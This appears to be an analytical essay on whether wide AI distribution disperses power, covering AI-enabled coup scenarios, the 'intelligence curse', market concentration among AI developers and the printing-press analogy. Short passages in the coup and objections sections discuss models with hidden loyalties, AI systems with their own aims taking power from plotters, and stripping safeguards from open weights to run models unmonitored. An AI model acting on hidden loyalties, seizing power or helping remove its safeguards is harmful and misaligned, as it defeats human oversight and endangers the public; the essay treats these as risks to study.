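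In the third route, a few people have AI that nobody else can match. They might be executives who use a new model before its release, or officials in charge of a secret government project. Davidson and his co-authors are most concerned about AI that is skilled at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design. A faction with a large advantage in these skills could outmanoeuvre its rivals for months, gaining offices and allies by apparently ordinary means, before it did anything that looked like a coup. The advantage would be greatest if self-improving AI let one project pull ahead of the others quickly.

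This is the route that wide distribution blocks most directly, because others with similar systems could find the faction's intrusions, expose its propaganda and anticipate its plans. In his essay for Meta, Mark Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario for human control of AI would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves, whatever safety reasons they gave. Meta trails some of those labs in the market and gains if they release more, but the coup research independently supports his argument.

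It is less clear how many people would need access. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, a much more modest step than letting anyone download them. If the danger is that a president has a better AI strategic adviser than anyone else, then giving the same system to the legislature, the courts, the opposition and a few rival companies would remove most of the advantage. Giving it to a hundred million more people would add some protection, since officials in one capital may collude and the public is harder to buy off. But the first few independent users matter most, and they can use the system without having its weights.

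The timing of access also matters. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that its engineers can secure important computer systems before release. He also suggests that the government might have "potentially some period of advantage in using advanced systems". He expects this to avoid an imbalance of power, because public releases would not be delayed. But the executive branch would still have stronger AI than everyone outside the labs for a time. Congress and the courts would need the same early access, or at least a record of how officials used it.

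Zuckerberg argues that those who defend society against criminals must always have more power and resources, including more computing power and sometimes better models. These defenders include the police and the army, whom a would-be autocrat would want on their side. Giving them a permanent advantage may well be sensible against terrorists, but it means that widely distributed AI cannot be the main protection against the state.

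### When governments don't need taxpayers

A government could also stop serving its people without a coup. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they generate taxes or profits, and because their votes or the threat of revolt affect whether the powerful keep their position. A state that depends on its citizens' earnings has reason to build schools, maintain roads and run honest courts, because these make them more productive.

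Drago and Laine argue that once AI can do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people can, governments would get most of their revenue from AI companies and from the owners of land, energy and machines. Governments would then gain nothing financially from educating people whose labour had no market value. Drago and Laine accept that parents may well still want human teachers, but answer that the state would have lost its economic reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages could not pay either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a related argument, and neither argument depends on anyone plotting to take power.

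Drago has a commercial interest in the subject. He co-founded Workshop Labs and discussed its privacy-preserving approach to AI in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

The argument draws on research on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and worse government than others. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives mainly on income from such resources. Its rulers can afford soldiers and palaces without taxing the population, so the population has less to bargain with. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenue begins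 to resemble that of these two.

Drago and Laine's own example of Norway shows why revenue alone is a poor warning sign. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. This fits a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

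Autocracies differ widely too in how well they provide for their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, and each went on to have a single autocrat in power for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the gap by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

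Other researchers doubt that the curse exists in general. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not tend to make them more authoritarian. They thought earlier work had mistaken lasting differences between countries for an effect of oil. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the damage appears from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and could keep the profits. If they are right, a valuable resource does little harm unless rulers control the income from it.

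The analogy is therefore weaker for established democracies than Drago and Laine suggest in their bleaker passages. Retired people supply little labour, and in most rich democracies the state spends more on them than it collects from them in tax. Governments still court them because they vote. People whose work AI had replaced could keep that influence as long as elections were fair and the winners could take office.

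For autocracies, though, Eibl and Hertog's finding makes AI look more dangerous. If fear of revolt made the Omani state generous, surveillance and armed drones that removed the fear would also remove the generosity. Drago and Laine make this point and add that a ruler can take back concessions won by threats once the threat has passed. The economic danger thus depends heavily on the military one, because losing their value as taxpayers hurts people most when they have also lost the power to vote out or resist a government.

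Drago and Laine want to put AI in ordinary people's hands, first as tools that make their work more valuable and later as systems aligned to each user. That could delay the loss of people's bargaining power for as long as they add something to what the tools can do alone. But if AI replaced nearly all labour, free access to a model would not restore that power, because the companies that own the land, factories and data centres would have the same access. Shares in the profits and a say in decisions would then be the most important things to distribute. Norwegians already had a say in their government's decisions before the country had oil profits to share.

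### A model trained in secret

In his post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that a superior model built in secret could give an existing authoritarian government lasting military supremacy or let it repress its own people far more deeply. He thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China gives only to its army, for drones, and its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

Amodei says that whether models have open weights is irrelevant to this danger, and he is largely right about repression. An American company that publishes its weights does not oblige Beijing to publish anything. A dissident in Xinjiang could not escape the cameras by downloading a model, even if the censors allowed it. Wide distribution has more effect on military supremacy, but it could either hinder or help a country seeking it. Taiwan or Poland would be safer with strong models of their own, but a secret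 Chinese programme could also start from the best released weights and use its computing power to improve them.

Amodei's preferred remedy, keeping powerful chips from China, rests on his claim that China cannot make enough of its own to overtake American models. If the policy works, it keeps the strongest AI in the hands of the United States, its allies and a few companies, including his own. That may be better than Chinese supremacy, but it does not protect against a hidden loyalty or a power grab within one of those companies or the American government. The safety tests he proposes might catch a hidden loyalty if the testers looked for one, but a test that applies only at release would not cover a model that its owners never release.

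### Objections

The most obvious objection is that these scenarios are speculative. Nobody has staged a coup with AI in place of soldiers, and the scenarios assume systems that can replace most soldiers and officials, including in physical work. Drago and Laine themselves expect robotics to slow AI's effects on the physical world. Still, the scenarios have some factual basis, since coups have failed when people refused to cooperate and researchers have built hidden behaviour into models. This evidence is enough to justify cheap, reversible measures such as audits, clear rules on whom military systems must obey, and access for legislators. It is weaker support for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody can undo.

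Institutions can also resist automation. Armies change slowly, courts and parliaments can forbid fully automated command, and officials have good reason to defend their own jobs. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are very slow to change, but they expect competition between countries to weaken this resistance, since a state that insists on human soldiers may lose to one that does not. They cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which McInnes and colleagues argue that military technology has reshaped societies in this way before. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small class of charioteers could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth spread more widely as a result. This supports the idea that cheap AI could disperse power, although an automated army also needs drones, chips and factories, which cannot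 be copied like software.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. In a comment under *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post that presented the report, one reader pointed out that people who used AI to seize a country could not easily use other people to keep the AI under control. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotters would have made it easy for them to take power. This risk might deter a prudent general, but a reckless one might still make the attempt and endanger everyone, including himself.

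Finally, wide access could help people plotting a coup. A colonel who commands a brigade already has troops, the scarcest thing a coup requires, and a capable model could give him the planning, propaganda and hacking skills that his small circle lacks. If he used a closed service, the developer might notice his requests and the model might refuse them, but if he had the weights, he could remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. The country's defenders would have the model too, but many governments with weak institutions also have few people able to use it well. This risk is a reason to prefer supervised access for legislatures, courts, journalists and rival companies. That would remove most of an insider's advantage without giving every ambitious officer a model without safeguards.

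## Does market competition keep control of AI dispersed?

Many defenders of free markets believe that rivalry between AI companies already disperses power, without anyone having to give models away. If a provider raises its prices, misuses its customers' data or slants its answers, customers can go elsewhere, and the fear of losing them restrains the provider. This works only while customers have alternatives, but several features of AI favour a market with very few sellers.

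### Knowledge that no planner has

The classic argument for markets comes from the economist Hayek (1945), who pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that nobody has all the facts an economy needs. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Official statistics leave out such details because they lump together things that differ in ways that matter locally. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

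These people also need to know something about everyone else's situation, and they learn it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Hayek called competition "decentralized planning by many separate persons", and he regarded monopoly as halfway between competition and central planning.

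The staff of an AI company likewise cannot know what every bakery, clinic or law firm could best do with a model. Customers find out by trying, and they can judge from the price of each request whether a use is worth the computing power it consumes. Competing developers can also try different methods at once, so nobody has to pick the right one in advance.

Hayek's argument supports wide use of AI more strongly than wide ownership of it. A baker can use a rented model to apply what she knows about her customers. Hayek also accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, and building a frontier model depends heavily on such knowledge.

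AI may also weaken Hayek's premise that local knowledge can't be gathered in one place. A baker who asks an assistant to plan tomorrow's orders has to tell it about her stock, staff and regular customers. A provider with millions of such users could collect local knowledge that no planner in 1945 could have obtained. It would still miss whatever users didn't type in, and it might use the rest for its own ends. That risk grows as the provider learns more about its users, and so does their need for a rival they can switch to.

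### Why AI favours large companies

A developer that spends $1 billion on training a model and has 100 million users needs $10 from each of them to cover the training. A rival that spends the same but has 10 million users needs $100 from each. The larger company can charge less, or spend the difference on a better model, and either will attract more users.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded, largely from these economies of scale, that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but the paper's suggestion that governments might regulate leading AI developers like public utilities does little to serve those donors' interests.

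The advantage of size shrinks once the cost of running the model is included. If each user also uses $200 of computing power over the model's life, the total per user is $210 for the larger company and $300 for the smaller one. The smaller company's costs are then 43 per cent higher, which is a serious handicap but much smaller than a tenfold difference. Vipra and Korinek described running costs as very low, which fits the short chatbot answers of 2023 better than systems that now work on a task for hours.

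Size also helps because, as Vipra and Korinek note, one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could. User data are another advantage. In *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the US Federal Trade Commission's collection of quotations from an event it held, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that big technology firms had a clear advantage from a decade of "commercial surveillance". Jonathan Frankle of Databricks, which sells data and AI services, said that one of the most expensive inputs was data labelled by hand, which a rich newcomer can buy. The commission warned that its panel was not a representative sample.

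In theory, the advantage from user data could compound, as more users bring better data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market with this feedback loop and finds that, if the loop is strong enough, a market with a few competing firms becomes a monopoly. The simulation doesn't establish how strong the loop is in reality. If it were very strong, newcomers would have found it harder to catch up with OpenAI than they did.

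Owning chips and data centres gives a company power over rivals that lack them. Google, for example, rents out computing power and sells its own models, so it could give its own researchers priority access to scarce chips. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses control of an essential input to shut out competitors. But customers can benefit when one company owns both the computing power and the models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 1950 result that a chain of separate monopolies, each adding its own margin, charges more than a single company that owns the whole chain.

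AI that speeds up AI research could eventually matter more than any of this. A developer can put a new model to work on its successor before customers see it. If each generation made the leader's research 10 per cent faster, while a rival's pace stayed the same, the leader would be working about 2.6 times as fast after ten generations. In practice, the rival would have its own models, and could hire the leader's researchers and study its products. Experiments would also require scarce computing power. Whether the lead would grow depends on how much of each improvement stays inside the company, which outsiders can't easily observe.

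### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the biggest firm here accounts for over half of the total. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0.

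Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 3.3. American authorities express shares as percentages, which makes the index 10,000 times larger. On their scale the example scores 3,000, well above their threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, applied the index to successive layers of the AI industry. The table gives some of the results, along with the number of equal-sized firms that would produce each score. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, packaging joins the two, and lithography machines print the circuits.

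| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about AI monopolies focuses on the least concentrated layer of the industry. He is persuasive about chips, but his figure for models probably makes that market look more open than it is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, so its users have already chosen to shop around. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT on their phones and companies that buy directly from an AI developer. Consumer use looks much more concentrated. OpenAI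 was the clear leader when Vipra and Korinek estimated visits to chatbot websites in 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Claude was still far behind ChatGPT in April 2026 despite rapid growth.

The index also treats each firm as independent. If the firm with 30 per cent in the example controlled the firm with 10 per cent, their combined share would be 40 per cent and the score would rise from 0.30 to 0.36, although customers would see the same four brands. A simple HHI leaves out the partial stakes that AI companies often own in one another. A high score also does not prove that firms are abusing their position. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who cautions that concentration may rise because efficient firms have won customers.

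### Rivalry among the leading developers

The strongest evidence for competition is how quickly the leading model changes. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that by mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times since GPT-4's year in first place, and that the median model had kept it for about seven weeks. The top scores were still close in September 2026, when Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162.

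Some of these changes of lead were between models from the same company, so counting them all overstates how often one company overtook another. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, two of the first four changes were from one OpenAI model to another, o1-mini to o1 and o3 to o3-pro. The index also covers only models that Epoch can test or find results for, so it might leave out a much stronger model that a company hasn't released.

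Newcomers have reached the top group of AI laboratories. In May 2023 a Google engineer claimed in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had significant protection from competitors. Vipra and Korinek disagreed, at a time when GPT-4 was well ahead. A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, they counted 16 laboratories whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4 (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). People comparing answers from the two highest-ranked models, with only the answers to go on, would have preferred the leader's only about 55 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding.

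Korinek and Vipra took xAI's rise as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. But few people can spend that much, and xAI also had close ties to Musk's social network, X. It merged with X in 2025, and SpaceX, another Musk company, acquired it in February 2026.

Prices have fallen steeply too. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release, while making its model better and faster. They compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit. Open-weight models add to the pressure because they have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

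Such low prices may not last. A company that charges only what it costs to answer a request earns nothing towards its $1 billion training run. If its model leads for only seven weeks, the company soon needs another $1 billion to train the next one. It can continue only while investors or another part of its business pay. Google can fund its models from advertising for years, but a startup may run out of money and sell itself to a larger company. Fierce competition could therefore leave fewer competitors, and the survivors could raise their prices.

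At least one leading developer may no longer have to sell at cost. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $65 billion in August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. The company also reportedly had positive adjusted operating income in its latest quarter, although adjusted figures leave out some costs. Anthropic's rise shows that OpenAI's early lead did not prevent a rival from growing. However, an established company with that much revenue can pay for training runs that most newcomers cannot.

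### Computing power and partnerships

The companies that own AI computing hardware are fewer than the leading models and change less often. By April 2026, five hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, owned over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's list of findings. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February that hyperscalers had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. Each new generation of data centres raises the amount that a newcomer would have to spend to build its own, unless it rents capacity from the companies it hopes to challenge.

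*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract investments, sales, partnerships and other ties between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. The best-connected tenth of companies had 80 per cent of the ties, and about 85 per cent of those involving computing power and hardware.

This is weaker evidence that a handful of giants dominate than it may seem, because a tenth of the 3,677 companies compared is nearly 370. The HHI for all the ties was only 0.020, the same as if about 51 companies had equal shares. For computing power and hardware, the most concentrated layer, it was 0.054, equivalent to about 18 companies. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising because the top tenth's share has grown since late 2023. But they also report that the equivalent number of companies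 with equal shares has tended to rise, which means less concentration on the HHI. Both trends are possible because the best-connected tenth includes more companies as new firms enter.

Counting ties also gives a small pilot project as much weight as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues accept that shares based on revenue would probably reveal more concentration. Their search started from 36 model developers, so it covers the companies around those developers best. Their individual examples are more useful than their totals for judging who has power over whom.

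Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and in October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also sells Gemini models that compete with Claude. Amazon, which also rents out computing power, agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia invested in xAI, whose main training system ran on 100,000 Nvidia chips.

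These deals have helped create competition. Anthropic and OpenAI needed enormous computing power before they had much revenue, and without their partners Google might have faced weaker rivals. But an investor that profits when its competitor does well has less reason to compete hard against it. A cloud company may also learn a lot about the developers that depend on it. These ties can also loosen. OpenAI now sells its models through Google's cloud as well as Microsoft's, and one account from April 2026 described its partnership with Microsoft as no longer exclusive.

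### What competition authorities have done

In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue, and varying rights to be consulted on certain decisions or to control them. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a developer to change suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. The staff did not find that anyone had broken the law, and they did not order any changes.

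Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. Merger law is designed for companies that buy one another, but a partnership can create a good deal of dependence without an acquisition.

Authorities have gone further against Google, mainly over its older search business. In September 2025 an American judge barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had become serious challengers to its search engine. In October the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search and search advertising. Cen and colleagues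 note that this covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers into Google's search results. The status allows the CMA to impose special rules on Google but does not itself require any changes.

These cases suggest that AI can weaken an old monopoly while giving its owner a way into a new market. A rule against exclusive deals helps rival chatbots reach people's phones, but it doesn't reduce the cost of training a model or supply a newcomer with chips.

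Akimitsu argues that competition law can't reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so an American authority could hardly break them up. But he also reports that one firm, the American company Nvidia, supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. US competition authorities therefore have more scope to act on chips than his conclusion implies.

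Vipra and Korinek proposed regulation closer to that of electricity or railways. If the economics of AI leave only one or a few suppliers of the best models, regulators could require reasonable prices, decent quality and equal access for all customers. This would address part of the complaint about domination. It would also give regulators considerable power over the technology, and a large company has more lawyers and lobbyists to influence them than its customers do.

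### Five giants or millions of owners

In August 2026 Dario Amodei wrote a long post on X about where he thought the market was heading. He wrote it after Gavin Baker, an investor, said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive had already called this "complete and utter nonsense". As David Sacks pointed out, Amodei's post did not directly address the alleged remark.

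According to Kahn, Amodei wrote that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and serving powerful models takes so much computing power. He said this was very different from claiming that only one or a few companies would exist. He thought open models only partly solved the problem because they also need computing power. Amodei runs one of the companies most likely to gain from concentration, so he has good reason to reassure regulators that no monopoly is coming. His admission that AI tends to concentrate power is more credible because it is less convenient for him, and figures on who owns the chips support it.

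Sacks replied that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". But preventing a monopoly would leave most of the centralisation in place. A market split equally among five companies would have an HHI of 2,000, which still counts as highly concentrated on the American scale. With six companies, the HHI would fall to about 1,667, below the threshold for that category, but six boards of directors would still decide the terms on which everyone else used the best models.

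Rivalry among so few companies can still do a lot of good. It lowers prices and speeds up improvement, and it gives the newspaper in the earlier example another provider if its own closes the account. It also makes it less likely that plotters inside one company will have AI that nobody else can match. (Competition may also tempt developers to neglect safety, which is a separate problem.)

Competition offers much less protection where the companies have the same interests. All five might want to collect more data about their users, or to block the same law, and a customer who objected would have no better company to switch to. The antitrust exemption that the leading American developers want would also make them less independent of one another, even if they have good reasons for wanting it.

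Competition also does little for people who deal with a model only because their bank or employer uses it. They may be able to change banks, but the new bank may use the same model. They would need a right of appeal just as much if there were fifty developers.

The number of companies also matters little when a single government can give orders to all of them. After the US government's temporary restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026, the British government began to assess how much losing the best American models would harm the country, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn cites. British firms could choose between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete fiercely for their business. But all three are American, so an order from the US government could cut British customers off from all of them on the same day.

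## Did the printing press disperse power, and does AI resemble it?

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type around 1450 in Mainz, Germany. Printers in East Asia had used movable type long before, but European scribes still copied most books by hand. By 1500 the price of books had fallen by about two-thirds, and printers had set up presses in more than 200 European cities. People who want AI widely distributed often cite this history as evidence that a society can give many people access to a powerful technology and become freer.

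### The argument from Gutenberg

Jeremy Howard makes a broad version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He co-founded fast.ai, which gives away AI courses and software, so open models suit his work. He argues that most societies in history kept education and power for an elite in the name of safety, until the Enlightenment, when societies took the risk of trusting ordinary people with schooling, votes and technology. He wants to take that risk again and asks, "What if everyone got access to the full power of AI?" Other advocates focus on the press itself, and ask what the Enlightenment would have been like if a few people could have controlled printing for ever.

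The comparison between AI and the printing press is popular well beyond the campaign for open models. The computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher, who wrote a book on AI with Henry Kissinger and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, calls the press the closest analogy to AI. *We are an information revolution species* (Palmer, 2023) is the most hopeful. Ada Palmer, a historian of censorship at the University of Chicago, writes in it that "democratizing expression always aids the democratization of power". Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, published the essay but did not pay her for it. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), is more guarded. He grants that print also brought the Wars of Religion and Mao's Red Book, but thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have print.

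For the analogy to work, print must have spread power, and AI must be enough like print for the same thing to happen again.

### Presses and the growth of cities

Economists have tried to measure the effects of the printing press by comparing cities that had one early with cities that did not. This comparison is difficult to interpret because printers may have chosen cities that were about to flourish anyway.

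In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Dittmar found that cities with presses before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities. One of his comparisons, of 495 cities, implies that a city with an early press was about 21 per cent larger by 1600 than it would have been without one. The cities with early presses had grown no faster than others in the century before 1500.

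To test whether printing made cities grow, Dittmar used the way the technology spread. Casting durable type required a particular mixture of lead, tin and antimony. Printers kept the mixture secret, and nobody is known to have published instructions until 1540. Most early printers had learned the method from Gutenberg and his partners in Mainz, or from their former apprentices. Printers who had set up a profitable shop had little reason to travel further, so a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press regardless of its prospects for growth. If cities nearer Mainz grew faster after 1500 but not before, printing is the likely cause.

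Dittmar found this pattern. He repeated the test with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. But the estimate based on Mainz is very imprecise. It implies that an early press made a city 78 per cent larger by 1600, but the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tripling in size.

The gains also went mainly to ports, where merchants could use printed manuals on arithmetic, exchange rates and bookkeeping. In cities without ports, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. Most book buyers were merchants, lawyers, officials and other members of the urban middle class. A few poor people also benefited. Thomas Platter had wandered Europe penniless and began school at 18. He worked as a rope maker to pay for books and became a professor and printer. This is good evidence that print spread useful knowledge and wealth,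 but a growing city could still have the same few families on its council.

### Printing and the Reformation

The Protestant Reformation is a better test of whether print took power from those who held it, because Martin Luther and his allies challenged a Church that claimed final authority over doctrine. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2012) asked whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant.

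In a simple comparison, cities with presses were less likely to be Protestant. Printers tended to settle in large cities with bishops and universities, where the Church was strong. After adjusting for such differences, Rubin found that cities with presses were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. He then used distance from Mainz, as Dittmar had, and the estimates became much larger: 52 points by 1530, 44 by 1560 and 29 by 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), puts the effect at at least 29 points by 1600.

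Because the jump is so large, the result depends heavily on the assumption that being near Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing. There is some reason to doubt this, because Mainz had a powerful archbishop, and the indulgences sold on his behalf provoked Luther's protest. Rubin did check that distance from Mainz was unrelated to several other causes of conversion, and he allowed for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the main reformers worked. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, again concluded that the press influenced the adoption of Protestantism, using a method that also took account of early mechanical clocks. But Rubin worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

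The historical record makes the link plausible. Reformers wrote pamphlets of about eight pages, which were cheap and easy to hide, and people read them aloud to those who could not read. Books were expensive to transport and authors had no copyright, so a popular work usually spread when a printer in another city made a new edition.

The number of printers mattered too. Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold identified the firm behind each book and pamphlet from central Europe, and summarized their research in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (Naked Capitalism, 2015). Of more than 190 cities and towns, 55 had printing before the Reformation began in 1517. Those with more firms then later printed more Protestant works, even after Dittmar and Seabold allowed for how much each city had printed before and what it had printed.

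A city with several printers might simply have had more adventurous citizens. *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar, 2013) addresses this kind of problem by recording the output of more than 7,000 printing firms and identifying owners who died prematurely and left the business to widows or heirs. An early death changes a city's printing trade for reasons unrelated to its citizens' opinions, so what happens afterwards is better evidence of printing's effects.

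Print helped to break the Church's monopoly over belief, but local rulers as well as readers gained the authority the Church lost, and those rulers set up many smaller monopolies. Princes and city councils often welcomed the reformers because they wanted to strengthen their position against Rome, and many towns seized Church property once they had converted. In England, Henry VIII made himself head of the national church. From 1555 each German prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his whole territory.

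### Censors and licensed printers

Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024) likens Gutenberg's design to open-source technology. The secrecy about type makes the comparison misleading, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500. But the early trade was open to new firms. Dittmar reports that printing fell outside existing guild rules and that rulers and the Church put up almost no barriers. The Church was one of the printers' best customers, ordering indulgences, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks.

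This openness did not last. In the 1480s the archbishop of Mainz, Gutenberg's city, ordered printers to submit German translations to his censors. In 1535, after Protestants put up posters against the Mass, the king of France briefly banned all printing. In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued an Index of books forbidden to all Catholics, and the Church kept an Index until 1966. Galileo's book defending the idea that the Earth moves round the Sun stayed on it from the 1630s until the nineteenth century.

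Rulers learned to use print as well as suppress it. In 1631 Cardinal Richelieu backed a weekly newspaper, the *Gazette*, whose editor had a royal monopoly on printing news in France. Richelieu supplied some of the articles.

England's system is the most instructive for AI, because it gave the government and the leading firms a shared interest in controlling printing. In 1557 Queen Mary granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, a guild of London printers and booksellers. With few exceptions, only its members could print, and its officers could search premises and seize illegal books and presses. Mary, a Catholic, wanted to suppress Protestant books, while the Stationers wanted to keep out competitors. Her Protestant sister Elizabeth kept the arrangement and used it against Catholic books. By 1637 the government had limited master printers to twenty.

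Authorities never fully controlled the press. William Tyndale had his English New Testament printed in Germany in 1526, and merchants smuggled copies into England in bales of cloth. The authorities in the Low Countries executed him ten years later. The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* retells this story in comparing the press with AI. Within three years of the execution, Henry VIII had authorised an English Bible that drew heavily on Tyndale's translation.

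Parliament abolished the royal court that enforced censorship in 1641, but two years later it introduced licensing of its own. John Milton attacked the new rules in *Areopagitica* (1644), which he published without a licence. He argued that people recognise truth by comparing it with error, that no licenser is wise enough to judge for everyone, and that bad ideas would spread by other means anyway. He would not extend this tolerance to Catholicism, and he accepted that once a harmful book had appeared, the authorities could burn it and punish those responsible. He later worked for a time as a licenser.

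Printing made a free press possible, but people had to win it through politics. In England, press licensing lapsed only in 1695, about 245 years after Gutenberg began printing. The House of Commons objected mainly to the Stationers' monopoly, the price of books and the searches of people's homes, and said little about free expression as a right. Newspapers multiplied soon afterwards, although the government taxed them and continued to prosecute authors for sedition.

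### Witch-hunting manuals and religious war

Print also spread instructions for doing harm. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual first printed in the 1480s, told magistrates how to identify a suspect, interrogate her under torture and sentence her. A local official who had never tried a witch could now follow an expert's procedure.

*Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao, 2024) compared the dates of witch trials in 553 cities between 1400 and 1679 with the publication of witch-hunting manuals. Cities became more likely to hold trials after new editions appeared and after nearby cities had begun to hold them. Publishers may have brought out new editions because interest in witches was already rising, so the timing alone does not prove that the books caused the trials. Even so, the manuals set out ideas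 that the courts then acted on. Historians estimate that European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

Printers also published critics of the witch trials. The physician Johann Weyer condemned the trials in 1563, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee did so in 1631, after hearing the confessions of condemned women. But Weyer's book appeared more than seventy years after the *Malleus*, and the worst decades of the persecution came after it.

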